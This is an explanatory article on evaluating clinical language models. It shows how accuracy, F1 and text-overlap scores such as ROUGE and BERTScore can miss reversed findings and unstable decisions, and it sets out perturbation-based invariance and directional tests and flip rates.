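# Testing whether clinical language models make stable and safe decisions, beyond accuracy and text-overlap scores

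## What do the usual scores measure, and what is a clinical decision?

A clinical language model is a large language model that doctors, hospitals or patients use for medical tasks. It learns patterns from very large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. Some, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, are general-purpose products, and others, such as Palmyra-Med, are built for medicine. Developers and researchers usually test a model by running it on a fixed set of cases and reporting an aggregate score, which is an average over all the cases. The score is either the share of cases in which the model gave the expected answer or a measure of how closely its text matches a reference text, often one that a clinician wrote.

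A reader cannot tell from that number alone whether the model would have given the same patient different advice if she had worded her message another way, or which errors were harmless and which were missed emergencies. Researchers therefore also change the input in a controlled way and compare the answers, repeat the identical question, and sort errors by how each would affect the patient.

### What the models do and how people grade them

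Clinical language models have many uses. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, list summaries of a patient's history, discharge summaries, help with diagnosis, and medication reconciliation (checking that a patient's medicine lists agree). Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, add billing and replies to patients' messages, and note that Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, has deployed GPT-4 to help write messages and notes. Patients also use the models directly. *More than Decision Support* (2026) describes people who consulted a model before an appointment and discussed its suggestions with their doctor, and some who tried to diagnose themselves when doctors had found no cause.

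The usual score depends mostly on the form of the answer. Exam-style tests such as MedQA, which draws on medical licensing questions, are multiple choice, so a program can count the correct answers. Summaries have no single correct wording, so researchers usually measure how closely they resemble a reference text. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers grade medical summaries, calls ROUGE-L the current gold standard among automated scores.

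Some tasks need both kinds of score. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) uses MEDEC, a collection of 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one error planted by clinically trained annotators. The study measures error detection by accuracy and recall. For the corrected sentences, it combines ROUGE-1 and BERTScore with BLEURT, which is computed by a trained model.

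| Task | What the model returns | Customary scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions | One option from a list | Accuracy |
| Triage (sorting patients by urgency) | A level of urgency | Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, F1 |
| Management advice | Free text, or yes or no | Accuracy against clinicians' answers |
| Finding errors in notes | A flag or a sentence number | Accuracy, recall |
| Summaries and notes | Free text | ROUGE-L, BERTScore |
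| Radiology reports | Free text | BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore |

Clinicians can also grade the output, and Croxford and colleagues still regard this as the gold standard. They describe several grading forms, including the PDQI-9, which rates a physician's note on nine qualities. But graders need clinical knowledge, training in the form and a good deal of time. Few groups can grade thousands of outputs this way each time a model changes, so they use automated scores instead.

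### Scores for answers that are right or wrong

In an invented example, a model reads messages from 100 patients and advises each one whether to come in the same day. Doctors have already decided that 20 of them need a same-day visit.

| | Needs a same-day visit | Does not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model advises a visit | 15 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 25 |
| Model advises no visit | 5 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) | 75 |
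| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here (15 + 70) / 100, or 85%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of patients needing a visit for whom the model recommended one, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients not needing a visit for whom the model correctly recommended none, here 70 of 80, or 87.5%. Precision is the share of the model's visit recommendations that were correct, here 15 of 25, or 60%.

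F1 joins precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by sending everyone in (perfect recall, poor precision) or by sending in only the most obvious case. F1 does not include the 70 true negatives. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 81.25%.

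These extra scores exist because accuracy depends heavily on how common each answer is. A model that told all 100 patients to stay at home would reach 80% accuracy, only five points below the model in the table, while missing every patient who needed care. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% and its F1 zero. When there are more than two possible answers, such as four levels of urgency, evaluators often compute F1 for each level and average the results (macro-F1). Like accuracy, macro-F1 in its usual form ignores how far a wrong answer is from the right one, so sending an emergency patient home and sending that patient to a clinic the next morning each count as one wrong answer.

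### Scores for generated text

Text-overlap scores compare a candidate, the text the model wrote, with a reference. The simplest of those in common use is ROUGE-1, from a family whose name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. It counts shared single words:

$$\text{ROUGE-1 recall} = \frac{\sum_{w} \min\big(c_{\text{ref}}(w),\, c_{\text{cand}}(w)\big)}{\sum_{w} c_{\text{ref}}(w)}$$

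Here *c*(*w*) is the number of times the word *w* occurs in the reference or the candidate. Because of the minimum, repeating a word more often than it occurs in the reference does not raise the score. Dividing the same numerator by the length of the candidate gives ROUGE-1 precision, and many papers report the F1 of precision and recall.

Ahmed and colleagues take a sentence pair from MEDEC in which the faulty version reads "Patient is diagnosed with aortic stenosis after physical examination reveals a double apical impulse." The corrected version changes only the diagnosis, to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. If a model misses the error and returns the faulty sentence unchanged, 12 of its 14 words match the reference, so recall, precision and F1 are all 12/14, or 0.86. The two words that name the disease account for a seventh of the score, the same as any other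 two words in the sentence.

ROUGE-L replaces the count of shared words with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L therefore depends on word order, whereas a shuffled copy of the reference would still get a perfect ROUGE-1 score. For the MEDEC pair, the longest common subsequence is also 12 words, so the score is again 0.86.

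BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) comes from machine translation and leans on precision. It asks what share of the candidate's single words, two-word sequences, three-word sequences and four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

*BP* is a brevity penalty, a factor below 1 when the candidate is shorter than the reference. Without it, a four-word candidate would get a perfect score if the same four-word sequence appeared in the reference. In the MEDEC pair, the shares are 12/14, 10/13, 8/12 and 6/11, there is no penalty, and BLEU is about 0.70. BLEU is lower than ROUGE here because each wrong word also prevents every longer sequence containing it from matching. Standard BLEU pools these counts over a whole test set before dividing, so a value for a single sentence is mainly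 an illustration.

Counting words has an obvious weakness, which is that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share none. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed comparing meanings instead. Their method passes both texts through BERT, an earlier kind of language model, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a contextual embedding: a long list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar lists. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and each token is paired with whichever token in the other text lies closest:

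$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \cos(\mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{v}_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} \cos(\mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{v}_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The reference has *m* tokens with embeddings **u**, and the candidate has *n* tokens with embeddings **v**. Recall *R* is the average, over reference tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any candidate token. Precision *P* is the same average over candidate tokens, compared with the reference, and *F* is the harmonic mean of *P* and *R*. In the MEDEC pair, "stenosis" has no exact match in the reference, but it still gets partial credit equal to its similarity to the nearest reference token, perhaps a piece of "cardiomyopathy".

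Two options change what a reported BERTScore means. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled score, (*R* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *R* is the raw score and *b* is the average score of a million randomly matched sentence pairs. If *b* is 0.85, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.67. Rescaling doesn't change how models rank, but rescaled scores can't be compared with raw ones. The other option gives more weight to words that are rare in the reference texts, which in medicine would often include names of drugs and diseases.

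All of these scores need a reference, and Croxford and colleagues stress that the scores' value depends on the quality of that reference. Experiments are needed to show how much the scores change when a text contains an error that would alter a patient's care.

### What counts as a clinical decision

A clinical decision is the action that a model's output recommends or implies for a patient, such as a dose, a test or a level of urgency. A diagnosis also counts because treatment follows from it. An action can be implied without being stated. For example, a reply that offers only home remedies in effect advises against a medical visit, even if it never mentions one.

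The Decision Identification and Classification Taxonomy for Use in Medicine (DICTUM) classifies such decisions in medicine. *Personalized Digital Care Pathways Enable Enhanced Patient Management*, a study of software that guides hospital care, lists its ten types: gathering more information, evaluating test results, defining the problem, drugs, procedures, legal and insurance matters, contact with other services, advice and precautions, treatment goals, and deferment. Deferment is easy to overlook, but waiting to see how a symptom develops is also a decision, and it may be the worst one for a patient with a heart attack.

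The most thorough way to extract decisions from free text is to have experts mark them. For *MedDec* (2024), a dataset of hospital discharge summaries, two experts independently labelled every stretch of text that expressed a decision and assigned it a DICTUM type. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) uses nine of the ten types, omitting legal and insurance decisions because there were too few labelled examples. Marking text this way is slow, and it produces phrases that can differ even when the patient's care would be the same.

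For comparing many answers, researchers have settled for something coarser. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, reduce each answer to three yes-or-no questions:

- MANAGE: should the patient self-manage at home?
- VISIT: should the patient come into a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department?
- RESOURCE: does the patient need a test, a scan, a specialist referral or some other medical resource? (Anything available without a referral or prescription counts as "no".)

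They ask the model the questions directly and request a "yes" or "no" answer. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B, then extracts the word from the reply, and the dataset stores it as 1 or 0. *The Medium is the Message* uses a procedure closer to ordinary use, in which the model first answers the patient's message in free text and Llama-3-8B then extracts the three decisions from that answer.

In an invented case, a woman having cancer treatment writes that she has been unusually tired for a week. One reply says that tiredness is common during treatment and that she should rest and come in this week for a blood count. In the order MANAGE, VISIT, RESOURCE, this reply is coded (0, 1, 1). A second reply opens the same way and also advises rest, but ends by telling her to write again if she feels no better in a month. It is coded (1, 0, 0). The two replies share most of their words but differ on all three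 decisions.

The coding loses information. Doubling a recommended dose changes none of the three answers, and conditional advice ("go to the emergency department if you develop a fever") has to be coded as a yes or a no. The model that assigns the labels can also make mistakes. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues checked its labels by hand and still list it among the limitations of their study. The simplification seems reasonable for triage, because the three questions cover what a patient will do next, but a study of prescribing would need other questions.

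### Invariance tests and directional tests

With decisions in this form, a researcher can compare two answers from the same model with each other, as well as comparing an answer with an answer key. The researcher makes a controlled change, called a perturbation, to the original message *d* to produce a new version *d′*. If *f* is the model and *g* is the step that reads off the decision, the test is whether *g*(*f*(*d*)) equals *g*(*f*(*d′*)).

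Behavioural testing, which examines what a system does with chosen inputs without looking at its inner workings, came to language software from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and tool for this kind of testing. One of its three test types, the minimum functionality test, is a set of simple examples with known answers. The other two use pairs of inputs.

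An invariance test changes the input without changing the correct answer, so the system's answer should stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues tested programs that judge whether a tweet about an airline is positive or negative, and swapped one place name for another. A directional test makes a change that should shift the answer in a way the tester has stated beforehand. They added "You are lame." to the end of a tweet and required that the program's verdict not become more positive. The tester can state a loose expectation, as in that example, or specify the exact answer.

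Both types come from metamorphic testing, a technique for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. A programmer who doesn't know the sine of an angle can still check that the program returns the same value for that angle and for 180 degrees minus that angle. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which adapts the technique to large language models, explains that the check tests how two outputs relate, not whether either is correct. This matters in medicine because getting a correct answer for every case means paying clinicians to write one.

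In a clinical invariance test, a researcher might replace "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack", add a typing error, or make an anxious message sound calm. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes. In a directional test, the researcher changes a fact. If a penicillin allergy is added to the record, the model should not recommend amoxicillin. If a stiff neck and a fever are added to a patient's headache, the model should not rate the case as less urgent.

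Neither type of test is enough alone. A model that sent every patient to the emergency department would pass every invariance test and the headache test, because the urgency it assigns never falls. It would fail a directional test in which removing the alarming symptom should lower the urgency. A model that reacted to every change in wording could pass many directional tests and still fail the invariance tests badly.

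The tester also needs medical judgement to identify correctly which changes matter. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" differ by one word but mean opposite things, as Alkaeed and colleagues point out. A patient's sex is irrelevant to a sprained ankle but highly relevant to lower abdominal pain. For this reason, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues removed cases of ovarian and prostate cancer, and any that mentioned pregnancy or menstruation, before swapping the patients' gender in the rest.

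## Do text-overlap scores notice errors that would change care?

A radiologist's report on a chest X-ray contains the phrase "no evidence of pneumothorax". (A pneumothorax is air trapped between a lung and the chest wall, and a large one is an emergency.) Suppose one model reverses the finding by writing "evidence of pneumothorax", while another keeps it in different words, "there is no pneumothorax". ROUGE-1 is much higher for the reversal:

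| Model's text | Words shared with the reference | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "evidence of pneumothorax" | 3 | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 |
| "there is no pneumothorax" | 2 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0.50 |

The reversal drops one word of the reference and adds none, while the faithful version drops two and adds two. ROUGE-L gives the same values because the shared words keep their order. A version of BLEU that counts only single words and two-word sequences gives the reversal 0.72 and the faithful version 0, because the faithful version shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

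The arithmetic is general. If a model copies a reference of *n* words but replaces *k* of them with words that occur nowhere in it, then

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

As in the MEDEC example, ROUGE-1 counts matching words regardless of which words they are. In a 50-word report, changing a 3 cm mass to an 8 cm mass lowers the score by 0.02, as does a typing error in the word "subtle". Other errors leave the score at 1 because every word still matches, such as changing pneumonia in the "right lower and left upper lobes" to pneumonia in the "left lower and right upper lobes".

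BERTScore may also miss errors that would change care. It compares word embeddings, and opposites such as "left" and "right" or "improved" and "worsened" tend to have similar embeddings because they occur in nearly the same contexts. If a report drops the word "no", every other word still has a close match in the reference. Experiments are needed to show how much this matters in real reports.

### Pairs of harmful and harmless edits

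Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, tested nine scores on 400 pairs of chest X-ray texts. Each pair consists of a real report and a version that a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrote with a single change. In half of the pairs, the change is a clinically significant error, meaning one that could alter the patient's treatment, and in the other half it is harmless. The changes cover twelve aspects of a report, including location, size, severity and negation. One harmful change turns a 3 cm mass into an 8 cm mass. A harmless one moves a breathing tube from within 1 cm of the fork in the windpipe to within 0.9 cm. Clinicians checked every pair.

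A useful score would be low for the harmful changes and high for the harmless ones. These are the averages for six of the nine scores, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match:

| Score | Clinically significant error | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| CheXbert | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| RadGraph | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |

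Seven of the nine scores, including all the text-overlap scores, were higher on average for the texts with a significant error. The other two, CheXbert and GREEN, come from radiology, and their averages for the two groups were too close to tell apart.

Much of the gap comes from how the team built the pairs. They kept much of the surrounding report when the error was significant, so that the error would be the main difference. When the change was harmless, they often kept only the altered passage, so that a score couldn't be high merely because everything else matched. Cutting the matching text lowers the overlap of the harmless pairs, regardless of how good the score is.

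In the pneumothorax example, ROUGE-1 is 0.99 for the reversal and 0.95 for the faithful version when 40 words of identical text surround each phrase. If only the reversal has the extra text, the scores are 0.99 and 0.50. The reversal scores higher both times because the faithful version changes more words, but most of the second gap comes from the unequal amount of added text. The differences between the two columns of the table are therefore weak evidence of how the scores would differ between harmful and harmless edits of equal length.

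The column for significant errors is still informative by itself, because it shows that reports with one such error had an average ROUGE-L of 87.9. Reports that models write from scratch score far lower. In a study of spine scans, described below, the best model averaged about 18. When two such reports are compared, one reversed finding affects ROUGE-L much less than all the other differences in wording and content.

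Li and colleagues also took four reports and rewrote each at five levels of severity, from a change of style (level 0) to a report that contradicts itself (level 4). A score that tracked severity would fall at every step. All the scores fell from level 0 to 1 and from level 2 to 3, but they rose from level 1 to 2, where the first clinically significant error appears, and again from level 3 to 4.

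The team's examples suggest that harmless edits can score lower than harmful ones because they change more of the text. At level 1, "mild cardiomegaly" becomes "mild enlargement of the cardiac silhouette", which means the same but has a ROUGE-1 of 0.25. At level 2, "right lower and left upper lobes" becomes "left lower and right middle lobes", which puts the disease in the wrong places but has a ROUGE-1 of 0.83. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for the scores of their harmless edits.

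Four reports is a very small sample. Also, one contradiction may not be worse than the three separate errors at level 3, since a doctor may notice the contradiction and ask about it.

### Other tests of the same weakness

A fairer test is to edit whole reports in several ways and compare each version with its original. Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Fluency* with lower-spine MRI reports, using fixed rules instead of a language model to make the edits. They scaled the scores so that an identical report gets 100 and random words of the same length get 0.

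Reversing the negations lowered BERTScore by 6.6%, the same amount as replacing ordinary words with synonyms, such as "small" with "minor". Moving findings to the wrong level of the spine, which could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong disc, lowered it by 5.3%. Adding stock phrases or repeating the text lowered it by 11.5%.

Palau and colleagues conclude that the scores are more sensitive to style than to diagnostic errors. This is true of the stock phrases and repetition, but the synonyms and the reversed negations score the same on BERTScore. The rules also change very different amounts of text. One pastes in the whole report a second time, while the location rule alters a few characters per finding.

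Their result for exchanged medical terms, a fall of 5.5%, is hard to use because they count these exchanges as diagnostic errors in the main text but as synonyms in the supplement. The list contains both, since "stenosis" and "narrowing" mean much the same, but a bulging disc is not the same as a herniated one.

The same study compared the reports that several models wrote from the scans. MAIRA-2, a model built for chest X-rays, described clear lungs and a normal heart in its report on one spine image before it mentioned the spine. On that dataset, its average BERTScore was 89.7, against 91.6 for the best model, MedGemma-27B. METEOR, an overlap score that also matches word stems and synonyms, separated the two far better, at 7.5 and 23.0. But a model could score well on these measures without being able to read the scan. MedGemma-27B and ChatGPT-5.0 had the best scores overall, yet when asked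 which discs were abnormal, they had a balanced accuracy between 50% and 56%, where 50% is chance.

The most direct evidence on BERTScore comes from false conclusions that models wrote in full. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) gave models the abstracts of the studies behind 81 meta-analyses (papers that pool the results of earlier studies) and asked for each paper's conclusion. In one condition, it first inverted the factual claims in the abstracts, and all the models wrote coherent but false conclusions that followed the inverted claims.

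Language models used as judges gave conclusions from true abstracts an average of 2.5 to 3.2 out of 5, depending on the model, and conclusions from inverted abstracts about 1. BERTScore averaged 0.835 to 0.855 for the true group and 0.840 to 0.845 for the inverted group. The inverted group had the slightly higher BERTScore in five of the seven model set-ups, though the differences were well within the margin of error. Nobody had trimmed either group's text, so the confound in *ReEvalMed* doesn't arise here.

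In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for chest CT reports. They prompted a language model to insert errors, mostly naming the wrong side of the body or reversing a negation. BERTScore fell by only 0.02, even with several errors in each report. The drop is small partly because raw BERTScores span a narrow range. If the baseline for unrelated sentences is 0.85, a drop of 0.02 is about 13% of the range above it.

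In a separate test, the team had the model reword reports without changing the findings, and the overlap scores fell by 1% to 49%, depending on the score and which model had written the report. They didn't independently check that the edits followed the prompts, so some rewordings may have lost findings.

### Transcription errors that clinicians rated

Speech recognition provides a test outside radiology, with clinicians' judgement as the yardstick. Some clinics use automated systems that talk to patients by telephone, and these depend on a program that turns speech into text. Developers usually grade such programs by word error rate:

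$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the program substituted, deleted and inserted, and *N* is the number of words the patient spoke. Like ROUGE-1, word error rate counts all words equally.

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) collected 298 imperfect transcriptions of patients' speech from follow-up calls after cataract surgery and from mock consultations with general practitioners. Two clinicians rated whether each error would leave their understanding of the patient's condition unchanged, change it with minimal clinical impact, or change it with significant clinical impact. They agreed on 79% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

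The researchers then compared the ratings with 28 automated scores using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two measures order pairs of items. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Tau was 0.21 for word error rate, 0.22 for ROUGE-L and 0.23 for BERTScore, ignoring the sign because some scores measure errors and others similarity. The highest value was 0.42, for a small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The scores therefore contain some information about clinical impact, but not much.

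Two of the transcriptions show how the ranking goes wrong. In one, a doctor asks a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat, which are signs of a severe allergic reaction. The patient says "not throat" and then confirms that the lips feel odd. The program transcribed "not throat" as "not so", which loses the denial, and the clinicians rated the impact as significant. The word error rate was 0.12 and BERTScore was 0.97. In the other, a patient asked about nausea says "been feeling fine actually", which the program transcribed as "it's sitting fine actually". The clinicians saw no impact, but the word error rate was higher, at 0.33, and BERTScore was lower, at 0.89.

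Each transcription contains two word errors. The dangerous one has a lower word error rate only because that patient spoke 17 words and the other spoke six. The dangerous transcription did better on all 28 scores, but Ellis and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they are not typical of the whole set.

### Scores built for radiology reports

Researchers in radiology have tried to solve the problem by comparing findings instead of words. The simplest method uses CheXbert, a classifier that labels each of 14 categories, such as pneumothorax or pneumonia, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned in a report. The evaluator runs it on the reference and on the model's report, then computes F1 from the two sets of labels. In the pneumothorax example, the reversal would get the wrong label and the faithful version would get the right one, however it was worded.

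This approach ignores anything outside the 14 labels, including which lung is affected and how large a mass is. *ReEvalMed* reports detailed results consistent with this. CheXbert averaged 69.2 for significant errors involving negation, against 83.8 for harmless rewordings of negations. For significant errors that turned an uncertain finding into a definite one, or the reverse, it averaged 60.3, against 89.7 for harmless rewordings. But when the report put a finding in the wrong place, it averaged 99.9. Each of these averages is based on only ten pairs.

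RadGraph captures more of the report. A trained model picks out the observations and body parts and links them in a graph. From "small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the left lung), the model would extract the effusion, mark it as present, and link it to its size and location. The score is an F1 based on the items and links that the two reports' graphs share, so naming the wrong side now counts as a mismatch.

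Harmless differences in phrasing also affect RadGraph's F1 score, because a finding has to match in form. When the CT researchers had reports reworded, the change in F1 ranged from a 42% fall to a 69% rise, depending on which model had written the reports. In *ReEvalMed*, one group of harmless changes to the description of a finding's appearance, such as "ill-defined" becoming "poorly marginated", had an average score of 25.9, though the missing context will have lowered that number.

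GREEN uses a language model to read both reports, count the findings that match, and list the errors, separating significant from insignificant ones. The score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}}$$

and it is zero if nothing matches. This comes closest to what a doctor would want to know, since a paraphrase should cost nothing and a reversed finding should count as an error. It also gives reasons for its score, which ROUGE cannot. But it depends on another model's judgement, which raises the general problem of whether language models can grade clinical text.

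A single error lowers GREEN less when a report has more findings. If one finding in twelve is wrong, GREEN is 11/12, or 0.92, but if one in three is wrong, it is 0.67. Sharma and colleagues found that one injected error lowered GREEN by 0.08 on average, about what the formula gives for twelve findings, and that two errors lowered it by 0.13. With multiple errors it fell by 0.61, compared with 0.40 for RadGraph and 0.02 for BERTScore. GREEN also gives all significant errors the same weight, so missing a pneumothorax lowers the score no more than overstating how enlarged a heart is.

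Differences in text length may help to explain why GREEN's average scores in *ReEvalMed* are nearly the same for harmful changes (74.3) and harmless ones (74.8). In a short fragment with one or two findings, a single harmless change that GREEN mistakes for an error lowers the score by half or more. In a longer report, a real error lowers it much less. The similar averages may therefore understate how well GREEN distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones.

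GREEN's list of errors comes from ReXVal, a dataset in which six radiologists compared 50 reference reports with four candidate reports each. They counted errors in six categories:

- a finding that the reference does not contain
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
- a missing comparison of that kind

They also marked every error as clinically significant or not. Developers of new scores commonly report how well their score correlates with these counts.

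Li and colleagues object that the six categories leave out sizes, distances, expressions of uncertainty and contradictions, and that the radiologists gave no reasons for calling an error significant. They also calculated the average correlation between pairs of radiologists, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors, depending on the category and on how the candidate reports had been chosen, and from −0.06 to 0.32 for insignificant errors. Some of this low agreement may be a statistical effect, because when most reports contain no errors of a given kind, a few disagreements can lower the correlation sharply. Even so, a score that correlates well with ReXVal is tracking an average of judgments that often differed.

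### Agreement with clinicians' ratings

Sharma and colleagues compared eight automated scores with expert ratings of chest CT reports. They picked the 25 reports from each of seven models on which the scores disagreed most, and clinical experts rated all 175. The researchers used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank items identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation with expert ratings was 0.70 for GREEN, 0.53 for RadGraph and between 0.26 and 0.35 for the overlap scores.

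CRG, a newer score designed for CT, compares labels much as CheXbert does. Its correlation was negative, even though it had been one of the most stable scores under rewording. A score can be stable simply because it ignores most of the report. The correlations come from the cases where the scores conflicted, so they probably understate how well the overlap scores do on ordinary reports. The comparison also relied on only two reviewers.

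Overlap scores did somewhat better at measuring the general quality of patient-record summaries. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025), six small, openly available models summarised 30 patients' records for a radiologist about to read an abdominal CT scan. Doctors wrote reference summaries, and panels of experts rated the models' 180 summaries.

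The scores' Spearman correlation with the experts' ratings of relevance ranged from 0.44 for ROUGE-1 to 0.57 for BERTScore. The correlations were 0.37 to 0.53 for completeness, but only 0.10 to 0.23 for fabricated statements. The experts found fabrications in 10% to 40% of the summaries, depending on the model. One summary mentioned alcohol abuse that was not in the record. The experts rated fabrication only as yes or no, which limits how high a correlation can go, but even BERTScore, the best of the scores, was a poor indicator of which summaries contained fabrications. The study is a pilot from a single centre in Moscow.

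Automated scores seem to match expert judgement better when averaged over many texts. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, appear to have used the same 180 summaries, though they describe comparing them with the source records instead of with reference summaries. They report the average for each of the six models. ROUGE-1 ranks the models in the same order as the experts' relevance ratings, except that two neighbours are swapped. BERTScore gives the experts' order with a tie at the top. The researchers conclude that automated scores suit the task poorly, but their figures suggest that the scores can separate good summarisers from bad ones, though six models are too few to settle this.

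ROUGE remains so common partly because it is useful for checking a model after an update. It always gives the same value for the same two texts if the software and settings are the same, and computing it is quick and takes little computing power. In the Moscow study, by contrast, the two model judges took an average of 85 and 200 seconds per summary. A sharp drop in ROUGE after an update is worth investigating because the model may have started leaving out whole sections or writing about the wrong organ.

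The scores are much less suitable for judging whether an individual text is safe or whether a model's advice has changed after a perturbation, though some researchers have also used ROUGE to detect such changes. One of the Moscow summaries gave the patient's temperature as 39.0 °C, a high fever, when the record had a normal 36.6 °C. In a 200-word summary, that error would lower ROUGE-1 by about 0.005.

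## How can accuracy and F1 hide changed decisions?

Accuracy counts a wrong decision as a full error even when it differs from the right one by only a few words, a difference that text-overlap scores barely penalize. But accuracy is an average over patients, so if a perturbation makes a model's advice better for some patients and worse for others, the effects cancel out and the score barely changes.

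### The arithmetic of accuracy and flip rate

Suppose a model decides *N* cases twice, once from the original message and once from a reworded one, and each case has one correct decision. Let *a* be the number of cases that go from right to wrong, *b* the number that go from wrong to right, and *c* the number that go from one wrong decision to another. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{b-a}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{a+b+c}{N}$$

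Suppose a model makes decisions for 1,000 patients, and after an update 60 decisions change from right to wrong, 50 change from wrong to right, and the other 890 stay the same. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, for example from 85% to 84%, but 110 patients get a different decision, which is a flip rate of 11%.

The *c* cases never affect accuracy. With yes-or-no decisions, *c* is always zero because there is only one wrong answer. With four levels of urgency, the advice to an emergency patient could change from a clinic visit the next morning to staying at home without changing accuracy.

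A large change in accuracy always means many flips, because *a* + *b* + *c* can't be smaller than the difference between *a* and *b*. If accuracy drops from 85% to 70%, at least 150 of the 1,000 patients got a different decision. But an evaluator can't infer from a small change in accuracy that the decisions were stable.

Accuracy also sets an upper limit on the flip rate. Two different decisions about the same case can't both be right, so every flip involves at least one error, and the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. A model that is 98% accurate on both versions can change at most 4% of its decisions, while one that is 85% accurate on both can change up to 30%.

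F1 has the same weakness. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the model correctly advised a same-day visit for 15 of the 20 who needed one, and advised 10 unnecessary visits. Suppose that after a rewording, the model misses five of those 15 patients, catches the five it had missed before, and advises unnecessary visits for 10 other patients instead of the original 10. Thirty patients get different advice, but the numbers of true and false positives and negatives stay the same, so accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, precision and F1 do too.

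A significance test on accuracy doesn't solve the problem. The usual test for paired answers, McNemar's test, uses only *a* and *b*. Its statistic is (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*), which is 0.91 for 60 and 50, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. "No significant difference" is a reasonable conclusion about accuracy, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model treated the patients the same way.

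Few papers publish *a*, *b* and *c* separately. Satla and Nagaraj (2026) report them in *Labels, Sources and Routes* for GPT-4o on 50 general reasoning questions. The model answered 39 correctly both before and after they changed the labels on the answer options, but 11 answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the identical questions changed four answers, so some of the 11 changes are probably ordinary run-to-run variation. Satla and Nagaraj chose this example after seeing the results because it illustrates the point, and the changes may cancel out less in other models.

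Attempts to improve a model can also affect its accuracy and flip rate differently. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the order of the options in 1,140 general-knowledge questions and counted a flip whenever a model's choice changed between rotations. GPT-4.1 mini had a flip rate of 20%. When it first wrote an answer without seeing the options and then matched that answer to one of them, its flip rate fell by almost 8 points, but its accuracy barely changed. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering raised its accuracy by 6 points, but its flip rate stayed above 50%.

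### Equal flip rates, unequal losses

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested four small models on 300 items each: 100 questions about biomedical research, 100 exam questions from MedQA, and 100 tweets to classify as for, against or neutral towards COVID-19 vaccines. One perturbation put a false health claim before the question, along with a warning that evidence did not support it. Another replaced medical terms with everyday words. The correct answer was meant to stay the same, so these are invariance tests.

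The false claim caused Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano to each change about 19.5% of their answers. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.0% to 58.0% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Zhao and Yang conclude that GPT-4.1-Nano changed more correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B more often switched from one wrong answer to another.

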